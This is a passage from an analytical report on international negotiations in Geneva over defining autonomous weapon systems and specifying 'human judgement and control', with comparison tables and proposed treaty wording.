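Sari, who also wrote the Lieber Institute article, would drop "identify", return to "select and engage", and read "select" as including identification, because people and machines share both identification and selection. In NATO's procedure, staff locate possible targets, test the intelligence, check that each target is lawful, rank them, and confirm just before a strike that the object in view is the intended one. If a machine must perform all of each task to count as autonomous, a state can escape the definition by giving a person a nominal part in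 one of them.

That is the better choice for a treaty, though states may not accept it. Italy wanted the definition to require autonomy in all three functions, and Norway called its own acceptance of that list a big concession. Replacing "and" with "or" in the list would not help much because, as Sari observes, if a machine identifies and attacks targets but people make every selection, it is attacking targets that people chose.

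A definition should also avoid describing how well the weapon performs. South Africa proposed covering systems that can "positively identify" a target, hoping to build in some reliability. Norway replied that this would exclude weapons that identify targets less reliably, which are more worrying.

The definition also has to establish which components count as part of the weapon. A drone may find a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may select it as the target, and a launcher on a truck may fire. Russia wanted the text to cover such dispersed systems as well as single machines. Israel feared that loose wording would make every outside source of data part of the weapon. The June 2026 draft called the components "functionally integrated", which several delegations found obscure, so the chair replaced this with "operate together". Pakistan accepted the change on the understanding that the text still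 covered components in separate units. Australia did not think the text was aimed at software that only supplies information.

### Whether to say "lethal"

The expert group's mandate refers to "lethal" autonomous weapon systems. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are among the states that want to keep the word because it is in the mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and others consider it unnecessary because IHL also protects people from injury and civilian objects from damage. Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025) adds that lethality is an effect of a weapon and may vary from one use to the next, and recommends removing the word once treaty negotiations begin.

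In den Bosch kept "lethal" in the name and added a clause saying that a system used to damage objects or cause injury could still be covered. The draft also defined lethality as the capacity to kill a person until he removed that definition in December 2025.

The compromise came under strain on 31 August, when Russia asked for the definition to require "causing death to a person". Norway objected that nobody could then tell whether a weapon was covered until after it had fired. The chair proposed "with lethal force" and told delegates he needed the phrase to get consensus. Panama asked what would happen if a civilian lost a limb in an attack but survived. Brazil suggested "physical force". Switzerland suggested "force", which the United States said it could consider.

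South Korea had a good answer to Panama. If the text covers weapons that *can* engage a target with lethal force, a particular attack need not kill anyone for the weapon to be covered. On that reading, the radar-hunting munition is covered because its warhead could kill. The phrase still excludes weapons that cannot kill, such as a machine that dazzles drivers at a checkpoint. Senegal asked why an autonomous system able to cause harm should be exempt merely because it lacked lethal force. Negotiators should leave out "lethal" unless their mandate contains it. If it does, they need both the word "can" and the clause on non-lethal use.

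### When a person chooses the target beforehand

People always make some choices before an autonomous weapon attacks. Under the June 2026 text, a system fell outside the characterization if the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. Designing or programming the system, or determining a set of potential targets or their characteristics, was not enough to exclude it.

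This boundary has a sound legal basis. The Lieber Institute article explains that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object under attack. An officer may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the vehicle in front of a sensor is one. A person who picks the object in advance can complete the check before launch, but if the weapon picks it, part of the check can happen only after launch.

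The word "group" nearly erased this distinction. Pakistan observed that commanders usually describe groups by their characteristics, so a state could call "all radars in this valley" a group of targets and exclude the munition from the text. The International Committee of the Red Cross gave the example of tanks in general. Switzerland gave the hypothetical example of a weapon sent to attack all the tanks in a populated area over a long period.

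The chair, In den Bosch, offered "specific group of targets". The Red Cross and several states preferred "group of specific targets", to show that a person must have picked each target. In den Bosch refused because a group of individually chosen targets is just several targets, so the word "group" would add nothing. Mexico and Pakistan therefore proposed "the specific target or targets". This was the clearest wording suggested that day, and Austria and Switzerland were ready to accept it.

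Brazil noted that after a person chooses a particular vehicle, a munition may search for it for hours or even days while circumstances change. It proposed excluding a weapon from the text only if the personnel had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland supported the idea.

The chair shortened this to "the moment of engagement". Singapore objected that nobody can determine in advance exactly when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target. Türkiye noted that weapons would now have to meet two conditions instead of one to fall outside the definition, so guided weapons already in wide use might be covered. Britain proposed "circumstances of engagement" and the United States proposed "timing of the attack". South Korea thought that personnel could determine only the circumstances they anticipated. Bangladesh worried that a state might satisfy the condition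 by setting a very broad time window and letting the machine choose when to strike within it.

Brazil identified a real gap, but a definition may be the wrong place to address it. India pointed out that the draft's measures on human control already dealt with duration and geographical limits. A treaty could exclude a missile that flies for 20 seconds from the definition and require a new human decision for any weapon still searching after a stated number of minutes.

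### Existing defensive weapons

Czechia did not want the text to automatically cover air and missile defences, or the systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets, because these have very little time to react. Norway argued that including them would do no harm, because they raise few concerns about human control and so the rules would hardly burden them. Italy preferred to leave any exclusions to later treaty talks.

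The simplest exclusion would be for "defensive systems", but it would be a poor one because any state can call its weapons defensive and air defences make serious mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The crew, who had seconds to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

The Pentagon directive offers a better model. It counts automatic defensive guns as autonomous weapons but exempts them from senior review if an operator supervises them, they target only equipment, and they are protecting a crewed ship or an occupied base from a sudden or massed attack. Drafters who follow this approach can adjust one requirement for a ship's gun without exempting it from all the others.

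### What states agreed in September 2026

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair left the characterization out of the first reading of the revised report on Thursday 3 September because the wording might still change. On Friday, before the group adopted its report, he showed the text on screen in a formal session and stated for the record how it should be interpreted.

According to the United Nations transcript of that session, the characterization is based on capability. The words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including how a system engages a target. The system's design purpose and primary function do not matter, and In den Bosch added that the group had considered proposals framed in those terms but had not adopted them. He also said that the opening words belong with the clause on effects, so a system with the described capability is included when it is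 used, whether or not anyone dies.

He then explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category or class within which the system decides what to attack does not take the system outside the characterization. A system that chooses its targets from "all radars in this valley" is therefore still covered.

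This record is strong because no delegation challenged the chair's account when he invited them to speak. Only Türkiye took the floor, and it called the characterization descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. If the text became a treaty, a state arguing for a test of design purpose would have to explain why the group had rejected that test. But the chair's statement would probably count only as drafting history, so the drafters of a protocol should put both points in the definition.

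The understanding also leaves a gap. Because the chair had rejected "group of specific targets", personnel may apparently identify a formation as a whole without examining each vehicle in it. Suppose an officer picks out a column of twelve trucks and sends a munition that chooses which of them to hit. The officer has identified a particular formation, so the system is probably outside the characterization, even if one truck is carrying refugees. IHL would still protect the refugees, since, as France stressed, it applies to excluded weapons too, but measures written for autonomous weapons would not apply.

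The last clause leaves the characterization open to change. The December 2025 version referred to later modification and to the "possible exclusion" of certain types of system. By August 2026, delegates were describing a clause that also allowed for inclusions. Leaving the characterization open helped make agreement possible, since a state that disliked the wording did not have to treat it as final. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) accordingly described the result as agreement on "the basic elements for defining" these weapons.

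The clause allows negotiators to reopen the subject, but it does not exclude anything by itself or let one state exclude its own weapons. In the CCW, negotiators would need consensus to change the text. Norway wanted to start with a broad definition because it expected that narrowing it later would be easier than widening it. Pakistan valued the clause as a way to improve the wording, but warned against narrowing the text so far in the meantime that worrying systems fell permanently outside it. In a binding treaty, such an open clause would invite disputes about whether a weapon was covered. An amendment procedure should replace it and specify who may propose an exclusion and how the parties decide.

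### Four weapons under three definitions

The differences are easier to see with examples. An army sends a radar-hunting munition to search a valley for any radar signal that matches one in its library. A ship's gun, in automatic mode, detects incoming missiles and fires at the most threatening one, while a sailor stands by to switch it off. A pilot locks a homing missile on to one tank and launches it. Soldiers bury an anti-vehicle mine that explodes when something heavy presses on it.

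| Weapon | US directive (2023) | China's five characteristics (2018) | Geneva characterization, as the chair explained it (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-hunting munition | Covered | Not covered: it attacks only matching signals and does not learn | Covered: people chose a class of target, and the munition chooses the radar |
| Ship's automatic gun | Covered, but exempt from senior review | Not covered: the crew can stop it | Covered: the gun chooses among incoming missiles |
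| Missile locked on by a pilot | Not covered: the directive calls it semi-autonomous | Not covered: the pilot chooses the target | Not covered: the pilot determined the specific target |
| Pressure-activated anti-vehicle mine | Not covered: the directive leaves out mines | Not covered: it does not learn | Doubtful: a pressure plate hardly "identifies" or "selects" |

The British definition of 2011 would also cover none of the four, since none understands a commander's intentions.

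Some of these answers depend on how people use the weapon. If the army programs the munition to attack only one known radar at a given location, people have chosen the specific target and the Geneva result may change. The ship's gun may fall outside the text while a sailor picks each target by hand. A definition that depends on use suits rules about attacks, but it causes problems for rules about design and legal review, which apply before anyone has planned an attack. For those rules, the treaty's test should be whether the weapon has any mode in which it can choose its own targets.

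The closing words on timing also matter for the homing missile. Türkiye feared that the phrase "the moment of engagement" would have brought such missiles within the text, because the pilot does not fix the instant of impact. The chair's explanation on Friday dealt with who identifies the targets and did not mention timing. Anyone applying the paragraph to a missile that may circle for an hour should use the wording in the final report, which UNODA (2026) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, not that week's drafts.

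The mine comes closest to meeting China's list. It is lethal, works with no human involvement after soldiers lay it, may have no off switch, and will destroy a bus as well as a tank. The only criterion it clearly fails is the ability to learn. Drafters might reasonably leave such mines to the existing mines protocol, but excluding all "mines" would go too far, because some newer types work much like the radar hunter. They detect a vehicle at a distance, compare its sound and vibration with stored signatures, and launch a warhead at its roof.

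## Choosing the term for the human role

Once a treaty has defined the weapons it covers, it needs a term for what people must still do when they use one. Governments and campaigners have proposed several since 2012, nearly all built from the nouns "judgement" and "control". They have argued about which noun to use, which should come first if both are used, and which adjective to add.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

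The first of these phrases comes from the Pentagon's November 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive required designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept those words, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) still treats the revision as the foundation of American policy.

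That sentence places the duty on designers, who must leave room for judgement. A separate sentence requires the people who use the weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. Neither sentence sets a level. The United States says this is deliberate, because what is enough varies with the weapon, the mission and even between functions of a single weapon. In the Lieber Institute's example, a system that shoots down drones under heavy threat may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city.

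The Pentagon's senior reviewers can reject a project that leaves people too little to decide. Without such reviewers, a treaty that used the Pentagon's wording would commit a state to little more than choosing a level of human judgement.

Mako and Al-Thani see advantages in this flexibility but doubt that it holds up in a long war. They point to Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people in Gaza as targets, and write that operators often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike. The Israeli military has said that its analysts must check every target independently. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since a person approved each strike. But if their account is right, that person exercised judgement with almost no opportunity to consider the target.

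### "Meaningful human control"

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the term "meaningful human control" into use in April 2013. A British minister had just assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, the group pressed the government to explain what that assurance meant and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

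The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" excludes two cases in which a person does, in some sense, control a weapon. "Meaningful" rules out a soldier who presses a button whenever a lamp lights up. The reference to individual attacks rules out an officer who sends a hundred munitions to search for targets across a province for a month. Many later users of the phrase dropped that reference, although it was the more precise half.

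A state that accepts "meaningful" concedes that some human involvement is too slight to count. Accepting "appropriate" doesn't concede this, because a commander may decide that very little involvement is appropriate in the circumstances. After an attack that goes wrong, a state bound by "meaningful" would have to show that a person had really influenced what the weapon did, whereas a state bound by "appropriate" would defend the level of involvement it chose. Neither term specifies how much influence is enough.

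The phrase "meaningful human control" remains in use despite its removal from the Geneva drafts. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November review conference, still has it in the title. According to the United Nations transcript, Belgium reminded delegates in September that "human judgement and control" was itself a retreat from the "meaningful human control" it and many others had wanted.

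### What each noun adds

A judgement is a decision, which someone can complete before launch. Control is the power to make that decision take effect. The commander of the radar-hunting munition may study the valley carefully, conclude that an attack is lawful and launch. If an ambulance then parks beside the radar and the munition has no radio link, the commander has exercised judgement but cannot act on a new decision. If the munition instead has a link and an abort button, but the operator sees only a green light that means "target found", the operator has control but nothing on which to base a judgement.

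Not all states divide the words this way. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) describes how several tried to explain the difference between judgement and control in May 2025. Britain defined judgement as the ability to make a decision or form an objective opinion about what to do, and control as the means of ensuring human intervention and limiting a weapon's effects. Australia assigned judgement to commanders and counted testing and preset parameters among the controls. South Africa described control as direct engagement with the weapon throughout the targeting process, and judgement as the higher-level decision to use it at all. Germany thought control already included an element of judgement.

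If Australia and South Africa both signed a treaty requiring "judgement and control", Australia could exercise all its control over a weapon before launch, while South Africa would expect someone to keep controlling it afterwards. The treaty would need to define both terms, or at least specify when each duty ends.

Israel made a related argument during the debate on the definition on the morning of 1 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that a human has already made the critical targeting judgement once personnel have determined the specific target. This fairly describes the choice of what to attack. It is less convincing for proportionality, because attacking the same radar may be lawful at six o'clock and unlawful at seven, when a school bus has stopped next to it.

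### Attempts to give the phrase content

Researchers began trying to define meaningful human control soon after Article 36 proposed it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, identified three components: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the attack is lawful; and designers have tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, well enough for control to be effective. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, and the Pentagon would have had few objections to the list. Horowitz and Scharre also warned against defining control so strictly that soldiers had rarely or never had it in earlier wars, since an artillery crew, for example, cannot recall a shell.

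Roff and Moyes (2016) asked for more in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for Article 36, which Moyes directs. They wanted technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user; accountability to a certain standard; and timely human judgement and action, with "a potential for timely intervention". Horowitz and Scharre's list has no close equivalent to that last element, which is the one most likely to exclude a weapon already in service.

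*A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) observes that the phrase attracted wide support partly because nobody had settled what it required. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof is more concerned with setting a floor, or minimum standard, than with completing the definition. She argues that any interpretation should meet existing humanitarian law, so that the new principle does not weaken distinction, proportionality or precautions. This guards against a state claiming that an officer's approval excused an indiscriminate attack, but it adds no protection beyond existing law.

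In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven shifted the focus from an operator's direct control to two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

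A munition that recognised ambulances and broke off its attack could satisfy the tracking condition even if nobody could contact it, whereas a remotely piloted weapon might fail it because its pilot was exhausted or misinformed. The condition is an attractive way to think about engineering, but it is difficult to enforce because an outsider would have to establish which reasons the software responds to, in circumstances its makers may never have tested.

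The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) favors a different object of control, the weapon's effects. It told the September talks that people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, according to the United Nations transcript. The ICRC regards this as a consequence of existing rules rather than a new one. Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks with weapons that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as the protocol requires.

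This table covers a hypothetical case in which the munition has no radio link and will search an inhabited valley for two hours. The answers are inferences from each account.

| Account | Enough human control? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Possibly | How much the commander knows at launch, and the quality of testing and training |
| Roff and Moyes | Doubtful | Nobody can intervene after launch |
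| Crootof | Only if the attack complies with existing law | Distinction, proportionality and precautions |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No | The munition cannot react to an ambulance |
| ICRC | Probably not | The commander cannot anticipate who will be near the radar in two hours |

If the search were limited to five minutes over an empty stretch of desert, the ICRC's answer would probably change, even though the munition still could not receive commands. Control over effects is the most useful of these accounts for a treaty because it reflects the danger of a particular attack, and a drafter can express much of it as limits on place and time. Its weakness is the word "anticipate", because a careless commander anticipates less. The treaty would have to base the standard on what a reasonable commander could foresee, as Canada suggested when it asked the September meeting to add "reasonably"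 to the text.

### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

In den Bosch at first put control and human judgement in separate sentences. His July 2024 draft, quoted in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), described "control" as needed to uphold compliance with international law and "human judgement" as essential to ensure that the use of weapons complied with it. The draft already omitted "human" before "control", but Article 36 still welcomed the passage as a recognition that "human control and judgment" were key.

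By May 2025 the rolling text had combined "judgement" and "control" with a new adjective in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Britain, Germany, Brazil, Australia and the ICRC were among its supporters in that month's consultation. Austria and Belgium accepted it but would have liked to add "meaningful". Brazil called it an elegant way of recognising that the control needed depends on the weapon, the place and the mission.

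"Context-appropriate" is narrower than "appropriate" because it refers to facts that outsiders can examine. According to Ireland, for example, open sea with few civilians may require less direct control than a city, and targets that are hard to tell apart require more human judgement. An investigator can find out whether a munition searched a city or a sea. But the phrase doesn't specify who decides how much control each context requires.

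Varella also records a sharper objection from Human Rights Watch, which thought the available level of human judgement and control should determine whether a context is appropriate, "not the other way around". For example, jamming might cut every radio link in a town where an army is fighting. If control need only suit the context, the commander can say that the jamming makes a low level of control appropriate. Under Human Rights Watch's approach, the commander would have too little control to use the munition there. In September, Sri Lanka likewise warned that militaries could invoke operational context to lower the threshold.

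Russia and the United States rejected the phrase. Russia called it subjective. The United States said that neither treaty law nor custom contains such a standard, and that combining judgement and control in one term would lead to more interpretations. Austria replied that the idea was not far from existing law, and that it is the job of states to make new rules. It cited Rule 19 of the ICRC's study of customary law, which appears under the heading "Control during the execution of attacks" and obliges parties to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The heading does not itself create a rule, so the United States was right that no general duty of human control exists under that name, but the idea is not new to the law of war.

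When the experts met in March 2026, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations thought this insufficient to protect civilians. "Care" echoes the Pentagon's directive on how people should use these weapons, and it is a weaker requirement than the capacity to intervene, as Pakistan later pointed out. "Good faith" makes a breach even harder to prove, because another state would have to show what the commander honestly believed.

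### The argument over word order

The draft report before delegates in late August used the phrase "human judgement and control" and moved references to context to a separate paragraph. Then In den Bosch proposed "control and human judgement", and the United Nations transcript shows that many delegations discussed the reversed order on 1 September.

Israel said that presenting "human judgement and control" as a single concept encourages some readers to assume that a person must continuously supervise a weapon in operation, although that is not the only possible reading. People may instead exercise judgement when they design a system, set its operating limits, plan a mission or decide to activate the weapon.

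Pakistan wanted "judgement" moved back before "control". It argued that judgement comes first in practice, because people must decide what the law requires before they can act on that decision. It also argued that if "human" stands only before "judgement", a reader may conclude that a system applies the control, or that a machine can control itself. Japan agreed that judgement precedes control but still supported putting "control" first.

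Norway, already uneasy about how much it had conceded, gave the fullest defence of the human link. It argued that because automation lets people hand over more and more tasks, the text should stress that humans keep a central role in the use of force. Humans have to interpret the law, apply it to the facts, and be able to make the weapon comply with the result. Norway said it could accept the new order if the rest of the text preserved that substance.

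Portugal had said that control must be inherently human. Britain replied that people must keep the judgement, but that "control" should be left unqualified because human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses to comply with the law. For example, a timer that switches off a munition after 20 minutes controls the weapon effectively while no human is doing anything.

The inversion is unnecessary for the timer, however, because an officer set it, and a text requiring human control can accommodate that as an indirect form. Software that decides when to call off an attack is a harder case. Finland gave an example that afternoon, apparently without meaning to help Pakistan. While discussing whether people could stop a weapon late in its flight, Finland said that onboard intelligence and the system's own "self-control" could abort the attack. A state could install such software,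 remove every means of human intervention, and claim that the weapon was under control.

The first sentence of the new text was therefore weaker than the old one under the test for dilution. The second sentence restored most of the lost strength by stating that "human beings exercise such control directly or indirectly". Greece accepted the inversion because of that clarification, and Bulgaria made the second sentence a condition of its support. Deleting it as repetitive in later negotiations would weaken the text again.

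The old order was also ambiguous. In English, "human judgement and control" can mean human judgement and any kind of control, because "human" may apply only to the first noun. "Human judgement and human control" avoids the problem. It would also help translators, who otherwise have to decide whether the adjective covers one noun or both.

Sri Lanka objected to "indirectly" more than to the order, because the word could reduce human control to programming before a mission. Nigeria asked for wording that would exclude nominal involvement. Human Rights Watch had said in 2025 that it was hard to discuss direct and indirect control without knowing what the terms meant. A kill switch is the most obvious form of direct control, but the control it gives an operator is limited by the time available to use it.

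### Ireland's compromise

Israel proposed removing the chair's condition that people "determine" that a use will comply with humanitarian law. Under its wording, humans would exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that the use itself complied. An army would then satisfy the clause whenever its attack turned out to be lawful and breach it only when it had already broken some other rule, so the clause would add no obligation of its own.

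In return for accepting the new word order, Ireland asked for text requiring people to judge whether the use of the weapon was lawful and to retain the capacity to "give effect to that judgment", however they exercised control. The text also stated that constant direct human control was not necessary. Belgium agreed to the new word order only in exchange for a stronger paragraph of this kind, followed by mandatory measures. Panama, Colombia and Denmark were also favourable. Pakistan thought the remaining distance from the American position was fairly small, because the United States had also spoken of people giving effect to their judgements, including through measures taken before use.

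Singapore and Finland objected to the last words of the proposal, which required that capacity "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore thought this came close to contradicting autonomy, since an air-defence crew has only seconds to act. Finland proposed deleting the phrase because every weapon reaches a point after which it cannot be stopped.

Norway replied that Singapore had misread it. If the law requires a judgement at some moment, somebody must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. On this reading, a ship's crew judges when to switch its gun to automatic, which sectors it may fire into and when to switch it off again. The law does not require the crew to decide again during the four seconds in which a missile closes in. Norway offered to write this into the text by requiring the capacity "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

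Norway's answer deals with Singapore's gun, but only under an interpretation that Singapore did not share. Finland's deletion of the final phrase would have weakened the text more than it seemed to. Without that phrase, a commander who could cancel the launch at 05:59 had the capacity to give effect to a judgement, even if the munition then searched for two hours while no one could intervene. The treaty also cannot simply require control until the point of no return, because a munition with no radio link reaches that point at launch.

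A drafter could tie the duty to something the weapon does:

> Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack shall judge whether it complies with international humanitarian law. They shall remain able to suspend or cancel the attack until the weapon begins its final approach to a particular target or opens fire on it.

The gun passes because its crew can switch it off until it fires, but the munition passes only if it has a working link. Armies that expect jamming would object strongly, as would navies whose underwater weapons cannot receive signals for long periods. They would probably ask for an exception for weapons that search only briefly, or only where there are no civilians. Debating those exceptions would be better than debating the order of two nouns, because each side would have to say which weapons it wanted to keep.

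The dispute went off the public record the next day, when In den Bosch moved the paragraph to an evening discussion for the treaty's parties, according to the United Nations transcript. The United Nations transcript of Thursday's session shows that India spoke of a provisional understanding on the human element, although Pakistan still wanted work on one of the paragraphs. In den Bosch used the inverted phrase when presenting the adopted report later that month. By then, Türkiye had stated on the record that the words do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

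### Whether the label matters

Human Rights Watch asked the Geneva talks to ban any system that by its nature rules out meaningful human control. It was equally willing to use the term "context-appropriate human judgment and control", because it thought the description mattered more than the term. Article 36 had called both phrases an "overarching shorthand" whose meaning more specific obligations have to spell out. The United States rejected the shorthand as confusing but also wanted states to concentrate on detailed measures. Supporters and opponents of a treaty thus agree that the detail matters most but disagree about whether it should be legally binding.

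For the munition without a radio link, the result depends on the content of the duty, whatever the duty is called. Under Ireland's sentence, including its last words, the munition fails whether the duty is called "meaningful human control", "control and human judgement" or even "appropriate human judgement", because nobody can act on a new judgement while the munition searches. If Israel's sentence is used instead, under the label "meaningful human control", the munition passes if the attack is lawful.

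The choice of label still matters. When a treaty's specific terms don't settle a question, lawyers rely on its general ones, and "human control" gives them a better argument against self-supervising software than "control" does. Other documents also borrow the term without its surrounding text. A contract that OpenAI reached with the Pentagon in early 2026, as quoted by Varella, reportedly bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The United States holds that the law contains no such requirement, and the Pentagon's directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of "human control". A lawyer for the Pentagon could therefore argue that the restriction never applies.

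The proposed ban on systems that "inherently lack" meaningful human control is another exception, because the term itself determines what is banned. A positive duty can use a loose heading, since its listed obligations specify what a commander must do. Under the ban, a manufacturer could argue that no weapon inherently lacks control if its user can choose a small enough area. The ban would therefore need to name the missing feature, such as a means of limiting where the weapon searches.

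Human Rights Watch's reaction to the September report shows how easily negotiators can keep a term while dropping the requirements behind it. The organization had described predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability as essential to meaningful human control. The final report affirmed control and human judgement but removed those four terms. Human Rights Watch complained about the removal, although In den Bosch said the report still required people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Human Rights Watch nonetheless considered the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. By its own standard, those negotiations should address the missing requirements before the name.

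## Turning human control into measures that can be checked

The Geneva drafts followed their general sentence on control and human judgement with a list of practical measures. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from 1 September, highlights four of these: a responsible chain of command; limits on factors such as target types, area, time and number of attacks; an assurance that only people can change the weapon's targets and mission; and a way to switch it off. Other paragraphs covered testing and how well users must understand the weapon. On 3 September, India said that these measures had received less attention than other parts of the text and needed more work, according to the United Nations transcript.

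### Why the limits come before launch

The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose what it will strike, or exactly where and when, but the law still requires that person to judge whether the attack is lawful. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. On that view, the commander must be satisfied before activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. No commander can do that for a whole province over a month, but limiting the weapon to one type of target, a small area and a short time leaves far fewer possibilities to consider.

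Militaries mostly follow such limits already, according to the ICRC. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and an operator can nearly always intervene. This suggests that the limits are workable. But the practice is voluntary, so militaries can abandon it at any time, and the ICRC sees it loosening as they invest in swarms and loitering munitions and broaden the range of targets.

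### Area, time and number of attacks

Suppose an army sends a drone with twelve small missiles to search 100 km² of farmland for rocket launchers. During its six-hour flight, 400 civilian vehicles cross the area, and the drone's software mistakes 0.5% of them for launchers. On average, the drone will attack two civilian vehicles. If the commander cuts the search to 25 km² and one hour, and traffic is spread evenly over the area and the six hours, the drone will encounter about 17 civilian vehicles, and the expected number of such attacks falls to about 0.08.

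| Search | Civilian vehicles | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² for six hours | 400 | 2 | 87% |
| 25 km² for six hours | 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100 km² for one hour | 67 | 0.33 | 28% |
| 25 km² for one hour | 17 | 0.08 | 8% |

The area matters less if most vehicles are driving straight through. A 25 km² square is half as wide as a 100 km² one, so about half as many vehicles would cross it, and the last row's expected figure would be 0.17 instead of 0.08.

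The drone makes fewer mistakes because it searches less. If the commander sent it out 24 times, to cover all four quarters of the area for all six hours, the expected number of wrongful attacks would again be two. Splitting up the search helps only if someone reassesses the situation before each flight and cancels the flight if, for example, a market has opened. A clause limiting area and time should therefore require a new assessment before each renewal.

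A cap of one attack per authorisation would hardly change the average for the smallest search, where a second mistake is very unlikely. Its main value is to limit the harm if the error rate is higher than assumed. If mud on the vehicles raised the rate to 5%, the large search would produce about 20 misidentifications, and the drone could fire all twelve missiles at civilians. With the cap, it would have to stop after one attack, and someone could check what it had hit. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway defended a limit on engagements for a similar reason, calling it a practical way to keep results in line with what the commander intended.

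The cap would have to apply to the whole operation, or the army could get around it by sending twelve drones with one missile each. The cap also has a military drawback. If the drone finds twelve real launchers but loses its radio link after destroying the first, the other eleven survive.

If a treaty clause required commanders to limit the area, duration and number of attacks "as appropriate", a commander could set limits of 100 km², six hours and twelve missiles and call all three appropriate.

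Existing law may already forbid the large search. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. But the army could dispute the traffic estimate or the error rate, and the law doesn't specify whether an 8% risk counts as a reasonable expectation. The ICRC would avoid that dispute by allowing autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This would rule out even the smallest search and, read literally, any use on most inhabited land, since a barn is a civilian object. A treaty could instead set a maximum acceptable risk, but governments would then have to state openly how many wrongful attacks they would tolerate. Fixed limits on area and time are cruder, but governments would probably sign a treaty containing them more readily.

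### Which objects the weapon may attack

IHL allows attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and on others that become military through their location, purpose or use, such as a hotel full of troops or a bridge the enemy is about to cross. A sensor can recognise a tank by its shape, but a hotel looks the same after the troops have left. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. The paper would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

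The December 2025 rolling text had a looser version that restricted the weapons to "military objects" (GGE on LAWS). IHL does not define that term, so an army could argue that the bus was a military object when the commander approved the mission. The words "by nature" prevent that argument by excluding the bus altogether.

The restriction does not make every strike on a permitted object lawful. Destroying a wrecked tank may offer no military advantage, and a military radar in a schoolyard is still military by nature, so other rules must protect the pupils. Armies whose opponents mount guns on pickup trucks would complain that the restriction favours an enemy without tanks. They could still attack the trucks, but a person would have to choose each one.

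### A ban on targeting people

The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, mainly because a person's legal status can change within seconds. Soldiers become protected when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless. States have not agreed on a single sign of surrender, and some regard a white flag only as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one preparing to fire it to a sensor. Whether a civilian is a lawful target can depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base can be attacked during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain. The ICRC also warns that large numbers of these weapons could keep striking soldiers who were already wounded and leave no survivors, which may violate the rule against denying quarter.

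An army could reply that enemy soldiers are lawful targets and that civilians may stay away from a trench line for months. That weakens the argument about civilians, but not the one about the wounded. The army would have a stronger reply if software could reliably recognise surrender and injury. The ICRC doubts that any general target profile could cover so many signals, but that prediction about technology may prove wrong. A permanent ban would be easier to defend if it also rested on ethical grounds, which the ICRC raises but leaves outside its legal analysis.

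The ICRC's proposed wording covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, as in the treaties on mines, and any other weapon whose target profile represents a person. It applies to weapons "designed or used" in this way, so a state could not escape the rule by pointing to the designer's intentions. It should also cover a munition that homes in on a soldier's mobile phone, though the munition's owner might say that it targets the phone. A crewed tank would remain a permitted target.

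The ICRC's text makes it illegal to "develop and use" these weapons. A state that bought its weapons abroad might argue that it had only used them, so "develop or use" would be safer.

### Changing the mission

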